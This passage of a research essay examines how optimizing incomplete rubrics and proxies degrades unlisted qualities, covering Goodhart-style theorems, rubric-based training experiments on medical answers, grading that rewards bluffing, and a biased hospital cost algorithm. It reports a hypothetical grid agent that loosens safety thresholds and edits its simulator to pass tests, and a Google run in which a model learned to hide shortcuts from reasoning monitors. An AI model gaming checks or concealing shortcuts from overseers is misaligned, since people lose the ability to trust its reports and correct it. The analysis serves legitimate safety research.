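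Whole-case judgement is limited by what the evaluator can see. An evaluator who reads only the transcript of a conversation isn't judging the whole case, even without a fixed list. If nothing in a post reveals who wrote it, a judge without a list can't take the author into account, just as Perspective couldn't.

OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make explicit instructions unnecessary. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't determine which moral trade-offs to make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model alone would decide what to refuse, and people would have no specific rules to debate.

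The company also accepts that explicit rules won't capture everything important about a model's behaviour. Its hard rules, which users and developers can't override, mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority among instructions. Most other instructions are defaults that people can change. For grey areas, the Spec lists considerations to balance and gives short examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a good answer supplies it, while a bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

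OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, says that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The current Spec groups its guidance under five values: care, human agency, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and being faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update adds guidance on using context and drops much of the detailed advice on style, but keeps firm safety boundaries.

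In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version of the spec philosophically similar to the old one. He complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If people learn moral judgement from examples, as McDowell thinks, easy examples are a weakness.

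Both companies now combine a core of fixed prohibitions with a larger area of judgement, but they give different reasons. Anthropic prefers judgement mainly because of how it affects what the model learns. OpenAI uses explicit instructions mostly because of what people can do with the text, and it describes the Spec's primary audience as human. These reasons are compatible, since a model might learn more from explained values while outsiders find explicit instructions easier to check.

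Someone also has to test whether a model behaves as its developer intended. OpenAI has published test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. An instruction to use good judgement is harder to test this way. The evaluator must either write criteria for good judgement, which creates a list again, or find a judge who can be trusted without written criteria.

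## The case for limiting the optimization of incomplete criteria

Supporters of the last of the five views expect both written criteria and judges who work without them to miss things. They therefore want to limit how strongly and for how long a system is optimized for a score, and to revise the score quickly when the results get worse. Some of these measures work even if nobody knows which distinction the criteria have erased.

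### Why the cheapest case wins

When criteria score different answers the same, something else usually favors one of them. One answer may be shorter or easier for the model to produce, or it may leave more room for text that earns points elsewhere. Even a tiny advantage matters if the optimization is strong enough.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a model produces answer x with probability p(x), and the answer's total score is g(x). After optimization of strength k, the new probability is proportional to

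p(x)·e^(k·g(x)).

If two answers differ in total score by d, optimization therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(kd).

The invented medical model began with four reasoned warnings for every stock sentence about seeing a doctor, and ended with one for every four. That is a 16-fold change in the odds, which requires kd, the optimization strength (k) times the stock sentence's scoring advantage (d), to be about 2.8. If the stock sentence scores 0.1 higher elsewhere in the rubric, the strength must be about 28, and if it scores only 0.01 higher, about 280. If it has no scoring advantage, this formula leaves the odds at four to one at any optimization strength.

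People lose out only if the answer that takes less work to produce is also morally worse. A short, honest answer can take less work than a long, evasive one and still be better. But many of the distinctions that criteria omit concern care, such as whether an answer responds to the particular patient or asks a follow-up question, and caring answers usually take more work.

The same thing can happen with actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. A well-run grid and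 one that has lost its protection can therefore earn the same reward, even though the second is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

### A model with four attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) formalize this argument. They describe the world by L attributes that people value, so people's utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The designer gives an AI system a *proxy*, an objective that rises with only J of the L attributes and ignores the others. States with the same values of the J listed attributes form a merged group.

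Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed resources on a listed attribute. The state therefore couldn't have been the best one available.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents limits such as users' attention. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the proxy is the sum of J of the four attributes. Optimizing the proxy then raises each of those J attributes to 10/√J and drops the rest to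 zero, so total utility is 10√J.

| Attributes in the proxy | Value of each listed attribute | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

This is good news for people who want to add missing categories, because each addition helps. But it doesn't tell us whether optimizing an incomplete list is better than doing nothing, which depends on the starting point. Suppose the site begins with a chronological feed, with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The designers optimize revenue and engagement. If the system wastes nothing and treats the two attributes in each pair equally, it passes through these states:

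| Revenue + engagement (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The early stages of optimization help, first by using spare resources and then by making worthwhile trades. After the proxy reaches 10, each further gain is worth less than what is lost to achieve it. The final increase, from 14 to 14.1, eliminates the site's remaining diversity and well-being and lowers utility by nearly two points. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when an objective omits relevant features, optimization can sacrifice any amount of them for an arbitrarily small gain in the proxy.

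### How low the floor is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem describes when the damage has no limit. It applies only if, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a *compact* set. This means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The condition tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or becomes harder to increase. When it holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

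In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The highest possible utility is about 6.6, with both attributes at about 3.3. If the proxy is happiness alone and beauty can't fall below zero, optimization ends with a utility of about 4.25. People who started with 3 of each are worse off, but people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off. If beauty can fall to −10 instead, happiness rises only from 4.25 to 4.32, but utility falls to about −5.7.

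Neth concludes that the theorem is too weak, because a high enough floor can prevent the harm. It is also too demanding, because the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, yet proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative condition is that some unlisted attribute is now above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. The first theorem then implies that full optimization makes people worse off than they are today.

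Harm can also occur when this condition isn't met. The recommender doesn't meet it, because a site with no well-being could still reach a total of 17.3, more than the initial 16. But optimizing revenue and engagement lowered the total, because it drove two attributes to zero at once.

The practical question about a rubric is how bad an answer can be while still meeting every criterion. A letter of condolence that meets them all might only be cold, but software for a power grid that does so might cause a blackout.

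### A complete list with the wrong weights

Even a complete list of criteria doesn't make strong optimization safe. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, the only two things its owners care about. If the agent trades one against the other at the wrong rate, it may buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

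The loss in utility depends on how inaccurate the proxy's weights are. If the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue 100 times the weight of the others, total utility is 10.3, barely better than optimizing revenue alone. If it gives revenue only twice the weight it should have, the total is 18.9, close to the maximum of 20. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist under various conditions, but acknowledge that this doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

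### Leaving things alone and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to stop the system from changing any unlisted attribute. If the proxy values the listed attributes correctly, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being stay at 6 each, and the total rises from 16 to 19.5 instead of falling to 14.1.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that a system that must keep unlisted attributes constant has to keep cutting back a growing tree if height isn't on the list. The system also needs a way to tell when it has changed an attribute nobody told it about.

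The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the change in utility from spending a little more of the limited resources on it. Their third theorem is that if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, increasing the proxy raises utility as long as the world stays close to its starting state. The designers can then choose the most sensitive attributes again. If they do this often enough for the speed at which the system changes the world, every round raises utility until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

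In the recommender, low attributes are the most sensitive, because the squares make an attribute harder to raise the higher it already is. The designers would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes are at 5, where they are equally sensitive and total 20.

This guarantee assumes that the system is efficient, so that it reduces unlisted attributes only to increase listed ones. A wasteful system might greatly reduce diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The strategy with the best worst-case outcome against such a system is to switch it off immediately.

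Both remedies require someone to recognize what the proxy left out. The reviewer noted that calculating sensitivities requires the true utility function, and designers who had that function could give it to the system instead of a proxy. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. A developer who never thought of the attribute "explains how soon to act" won't notice that it has become the most sensitive attribute of a medical answer. Some training methods revise their rubrics as the model changes, but they still need a way to identify what to add.

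### Stopping without knowing what is missing

Neth suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization". Developers optimize the best proxy they can find, stop if things get worse overall, and then look for a better one. They only need to know whether things are improving, so they don't have to measure every attribute or name the missing distinction. A medical company could have doctors read a sample of answers each week and pause training if the doctors liked the new answers less.

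This still depends on whole-case judgement, and the judges may be slow to notice damage. Neth warns that the effects of optimization can be delayed and things may get worse for unrelated reasons. The recommender's designers would probably see ad revenue immediately, while a decline in community well-being might take years to show.

Other limits work even if no one notices a problem. Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilizers*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, which choose at random from a top fraction of actions instead of always choosing the best one. Suppose that 1% of a model's ordinary answers are harmful in a way that no criterion records. If a quantilizer chooses from the top tenth of those answers, it has at most a 10% chance of choosing a harmful one, even if every harmful answer gets a high score.

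A similar limit applies to generating several answers and keeping the best, because a harmful answer can be selected only if the model generates one. The chance of selecting a harmful answer is at most 9.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, so making more attempts leaves much less protection. Neither limit protects much against a fault that is already common. If 20% of answers contain the stock sentence and it scores well, those answers could fill the whole top tenth.

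Developers often limit optimization by stopping training early or penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information about what people value can improve on the starting point, if the designer chooses the proxy and the strength of optimization well. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". The proof doesn't give developers a way to find that strength, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining a system also limits the value it can produce.

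They also argue that making a proxy safe under unlimited optimization would take a prohibitive amount of information, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for an agent like the one on the power grid. That figure is only an illustration. The theorem behind it assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about other outcomes or, in a second version, nothing about outcomes outside its cluster. People generalize much more than that, and if AI systems can too, they may need far less information.

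*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that some proxies never become harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce performance on the real goal. The effect depends on the measure, the environment and the available choices, so designers need to test a proxy under the optimization pressure it will face in use. *Take Goodhart Seriously* is more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can predict how badly a given proxy will fail, because nobody can write down the true goal.

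### Teachers, test scores and a distortion index

Economists have studied a similar problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models a worker who has several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. Its examples include the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström explained that teachers paid this way might spend too little time on skills that are harder to measure, such as creativity. Weaker incentives are therefore better, and a fixed salary would produce more balanced effort. This argument supports limiting optimization even when the measure is accurate.

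Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. More effort on a quality always improves it, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into a quality the evaluation omits, and usually puts in less, so the overall result is worse than it could have been.

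They also propose a *distortion index*, which is meant to predict before release where a model will spend too much or too little effort. Let wᵢ be the true importance of quality i, rᵢ its weight in the evaluation, and λ the extent to which the evaluation, rather than what people really want, drives the agent. Then

Dᵢ = λ·rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a listed quality, and

Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an unlisted one.

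The table below applies this to an invented medical rubric. Four qualities are equally important (wᵢ = 1), so the best plan gives each 25% of the effort. λ is 0.6, and quality rises with the square root of effort.

| Quality | Weight in the rubric | Distortion index | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | 1.6 | 66% |
| Gets the facts right | 1 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Explains how soon to act | Not listed | 0.4 | 4% |
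| Responds to the patient's fear | Not listed | 0.4 | 4% |

The index shows that this rubric overvalues advice to see a doctor. Wang and Huang use the index in the same way to explain needlessly long answers and sycophancy, where training rewards pleasing the user more than it should.

The index doesn't help developers find an erased distinction, because it gives every unlisted quality the same value, 1 − λ, whether that quality is vital or trivial. The table includes the two unlisted qualities only because someone thought of them. Wang and Huang's procedure for using the index begins by identifying all N qualities, and a developer who could do that would already have found the missing one.

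The index can also mislead about listed qualities, because they compete for the same budget. Wang and Huang claim that a listed quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1, at least when effort improves every quality in the same way. But if the rubric gave a weight of 10 to advising a doctor and 1.5 to getting the facts right, the index for facts would be 1.3, while their share of the effort would fall to about 4%.

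Wang and Huang argue that lists of criteria will cover a smaller share of an agent's qualities as it gets more tools, because each tool can interact with every other one. If every pair matters, an agent with ten tools has at least 55 qualities to check: one for each tool and one for each of the 45 pairs. An agent with a hundred tools has at least 5,050. Five tests per tool could cover at most 91% of the qualities in the first case and 10% in the second. These percentages depend on how finely someone divides quality into parts, as Wang and Huang accept, but testing every combination gets harder as the number of tools grows.

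They doubt that a judge without a list can solve this, because a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This objection fails in their own model, where the true value of an answer is also a single number and an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. A single score can reflect many qualities at once, so the outcome depends on whether the judge notices the ones that matter.

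### Is effort really fixed?

Both models assume that qualities compete for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem holds only because lowering an unlisted attribute frees resources for a listed one. Wang and Huang justify their fixed budget by pointing out that a model has finite computation at any moment, but the qualities people care about don't necessarily compete for that computation. For example, a model can often name a worrying symptom and tell the user to see a doctor in the same short answer.

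Whether listed and unlisted qualities compete for effort depends on the task. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks *substitutes* if effort on one makes the other harder, and *complements* if it makes the other easier. The models above are mostly about substitutes. Suppose instead that every unit of effort on accuracy also produces half a unit of clarity. An agent that puts ten units into accuracy, the only listed quality, then also produces five units of clarity, and stronger optimization of accuracy makes its answers clearer. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but argue that some of it remains as long as an unlisted quality is imperfectly linked to the listed ones.

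A quality can also suffer when effort isn't scarce. The medical model that answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters had been rewarded in training for adding material, and the additions buried the advice to see a doctor. A larger budget might have made this worse. A limit on length would probably have helped, but someone would first have had to realize that a long answer can hide what a parent needs to know. Experiments are needed to find out how often training damages unlisted qualities in practice.

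Limits on optimization also don't prevent harm that has other causes. Moderators left attacks on black children online by applying Facebook's rule as written, without optimizing anything. Staying close to the starting point also preserves any injustice in it, which was the five women's complaint about General Motors' layoff rule.

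## What training does to a distinction that the criteria omit

In theory, optimization sacrifices a quality missing from the criteria when it competes with the listed qualities for effort. Evidence of how much people lose in practice comes from a hospital programme, tests of factual knowledge and several recent experiments in training language models. In the hospital programme, the oldest example, an organization used a score to choose among people but did not optimize the cases being scored.

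### Patients with the same predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, which its manufacturer had trained to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Such an algorithm can give the same low score to a healthy patient and to an ill patient who gets little care, because both cost little.

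Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected anyone above the 97th percentile of predicted risk. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest reasons including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

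The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked whether the predictions were calibrated by race would have approved the algorithm. That check compares predictions with the label, so it couldn't reveal that cost was the wrong label.

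To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, again excluding race, and gave each a different label to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
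| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. Nobody had to collect new information, because the insurance records already contained diagnoses. The distinction disappeared only when the manufacturer chose what to predict, so it was much easier to recover than one that nobody had recorded.

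The larger change often cited from the paper, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. That change indicates the size of the disparity, but none of the new labels produced it.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

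Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, since they saw more information about patients above the 55th percentile and could consider enrolling them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

These patients didn't change their behaviour to get a better score, so the number of people the label harmed depended on how many ill patients already received little care. But training changes a language model's behaviour to raise its score, so the model can produce more of whichever kind of answer the score doesn't penalize.

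### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Many tests of factual knowledge give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a false answer and an honest "I don't know" get the same score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. If a model's guess has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure.

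OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong ones. If graders subtracted a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51. The comparison shows that an accuracy score can hide a large difference in honesty about uncertainty. It doesn't prove that grading caused o4-mini to guess, because the models differ in many other ways.

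Penalizing wrong answers is a simple fix. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing improves the expected score only when p is greater than k/(k + 1), so with a three-point penalty, it helps to answer only when confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions. Some graders have since moved in this direction. AA-Omniscience, released by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in November 2025, deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions.

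### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

Omissions are harder to spot in a rubric with dozens of criteria. When the judge model gives credit for criteria the answers don't meet, a model's score can rise while its answers get worse. A better judge would fix that, but if the rubric omits something important, even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6)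 agreed with the stronger judge on about 92% of criteria, and with the weak judge on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

To measure judge error, the panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated how much of the credit on criteria for which the model had just started to earn it all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge similarly.

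Stronger and weaker judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it was supposed to state, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. In one example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

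Fan and Yoon also tested how common such mistakes are. They took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion and used another model to delete everything that met it, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of these criteria, and a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, for 69.8%.

Judge errors like these can erase a distinction that the rubric states clearly. The model in training doesn't receive the rubric, only a total based on the judge's verdicts. If the judge can't tell a question about location from a remark about regions, training doesn't favor asking the question over making the remark. Whether the judge or the rubric is at fault matters mainly to the developers, who would waste time rewriting a criterion that was already clear.

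### When a better judge prefers worse answers

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The three panel models judged the answers both with and without each question's rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the same models judged both times, a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

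The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The changes in this table come from unrounded ratings.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

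Training improved completeness and made everything else worse. A stronger judge only reduced the damage. In the researchers' comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they contained. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something bad, such as a false statement. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead someone. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid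 this" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The criteria for safety disclaimers resemble the invented criterion "advises seeing a doctor". After training, the model met 60.4% of them, up from 25.6%, but the panel's safety rating fell by 0.15. More disclaimers evidently didn't make the answers safer in the panel's view, though the drop is too small to show that the answers became dangerous.

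Longer answers also contained more false claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, answers that met more of the "contain this" criteria had about the same proportion of false claims but more of them in total, so a patient who read the whole answer would encounter more falsehoods.

The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a benchmark where doctors wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight depended on avoiding something bad. The same trained model lost only 0.24 points of overall quality there, and its safety rating barely changed. This fits the explanation, but the questions also differed, so the balance of the rubrics may not be the reason.

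### How far to trust the reversal

Three language models, not doctors, gave the verdicts without a rubric, and they may share some blind spots. Their instructions also listed five qualities to consider, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is reasonable advice, but it favours the untrained model's style. The comparison was therefore partly between a long list of criteria for each question and a short general list that included what the long one neglected. This is good evidence that the rubrics omitted these qualities, but weaker evidence that a reader without these instructions would have minded their loss as much.

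Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained one model per setting, so they don't know how much the results would vary with a different random seed. They also didn't change the rubrics and train again, so the link between the rubrics' contents and the worse answers is a correlation.

The paper also proposes a warning sign that doesn't need a panel: the gap between how likely the model is to write certain answers with the rubric and without it. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's demands without being shown them. In all four runs it closely tracked the panel's rubric scores, and with the weak judge it stopped shrinking around the time those scores peaked. The gap can alert developers to judge error but not to anything missing from the rubric, because a model that has fully absorbed an incomplete rubric would look like a success.

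### A triage decision and a reminder to drink water

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published four months later, found the same reversal and did change the rewards. It attributes much of the problem to adding up scores across the criteria, which lets a reminder to drink water earn as much as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight. Two easy reminders then more than make up for a wrong triage decision. If the weight of triage is tripled, four reminders are enough, and these are still easy to add. When the researchers tripled the weights of the criteria tagged as critical and gave no weight to formatting or duplicates, the trained model scored only 25.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 under the original weights and 54.1 before training.

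The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so changes of that size are probably noise.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
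| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

A model could thus delete the most important advice, name one more item and score about six points higher. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested them every 50 steps, they found that most of the damage came early in training. The score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300.

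Answer length does not explain the low score on the physicians' criteria, although frontier evaluations on HealthBench now penalize longer answers. When the researchers halved the maximum length in training, answers became 42% shorter but scored 27.1, hardly any better. The training data does not explain the low score either, since a model trained to imitate good answers to similar questions, with no rubric reward, scored 66.3.

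Two changes to the reward helped by similar amounts. Regrouping the criteria raised the score from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Keeping the ordinary sum but adding one general criterion raised it to 34.2. That criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The second result is the clearest support for Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because adding something the rubrics had omitted recovered part of what training had destroyed. Omission and summing both seem to matter, and fixing either one left the model far below its starting point.

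These results come from three training runs per method, so they are less likely to be due to chance. The judge was again a language model, but its judgments matched an individual doctor's almost as often as two doctors' judgments matched each other.

Training on an incomplete list doesn't always make the unlisted qualities worse. The researchers also scored models in four subjects on general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. Scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. It is unclear why writing improved. In science, whether the answers got better or worse depends on the judge. When comparing whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always chose the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one in 90% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. DeepSeek-V4-Pro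 apparently gave more weight to the added completeness than to the added length.

### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in a training run at Google. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Google meant to penalize shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model could avoid that part of the penalty by not taking a shortcut, or by taking one and not mentioning it. Judged only by its written reasoning, a model that hid a shortcut looked the same as one that had solved the problem honestly.

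During training, the share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start had grown to about 126. The unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen far fewer mentions of shortcuts and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

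Google also examined a comparable later run, in which the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning. The model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the earlier silence. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in models that people use. It also doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone. Training may simply have made certain words less likely, but either way the people overseeing the model lost information they needed.

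### Which of these losses are moral?

A worse answer isn't necessarily morally worse. If a medical answer takes two extra minutes to read, most people would call it badly written but not immoral.

The hospital algorithm, by contrast, clearly erased a moral distinction. The programme existed to help people with the greatest health needs, and a sick patient who could not get care has at least as strong a claim to that help as an equally sick patient who could. The algorithm gave the two patients different scores, and gave the one without care the same score as someone healthier. It also affected real people, unlike any of the training experiments.

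Grading that treats "I don't know" like a false answer also erases a moral distinction, at least when someone will rely on the answer. Someone who hears "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a bluff may lead them into a mistake. Comparing the two OpenAI models shows that the score omitted this distinction, but not how much of the difference between the models came from training on such scores. Google's accident is more direct evidence of what training does, because Google could follow one model as it hid more of its shortcuts. Overseers have good reason to treat a hidden shortcut differently from honest work, whether or not the model can be blamed for hiding it.

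Mahmoud and colleagues mostly measured ordinary quality. Padding and digressions account for the largest declines, and the safety rating barely changed. The additional false claims are more serious, since a patient might act on one, but the ratings don't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones.

The triage study falls in between. In one of its examples, the advice to call the emergency services appears only after more than 2,000 characters, and a delay in reading it could be fatal. But the physicians' criteria also cover matters such as hedging and communication, so we can't tell from the lower score how many answers put anyone at risk. To measure the moral loss directly, researchers would have to count the answers that buried or omitted urgent advice before and after training.

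## Do detailed definitions make evaluators separate the cases?

After someone adds a missing distinction to a scheme, the evaluator still has to apply it. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines made people agree much more often about which posts were hateful. But language models now do much of this work, and they have already learned some notion of hate speech in training. A new definition might lead a model to separate cases it had merged, or it might make the model more lenient with every case or change only the reasons it gives.

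### How much a definition changes the labels

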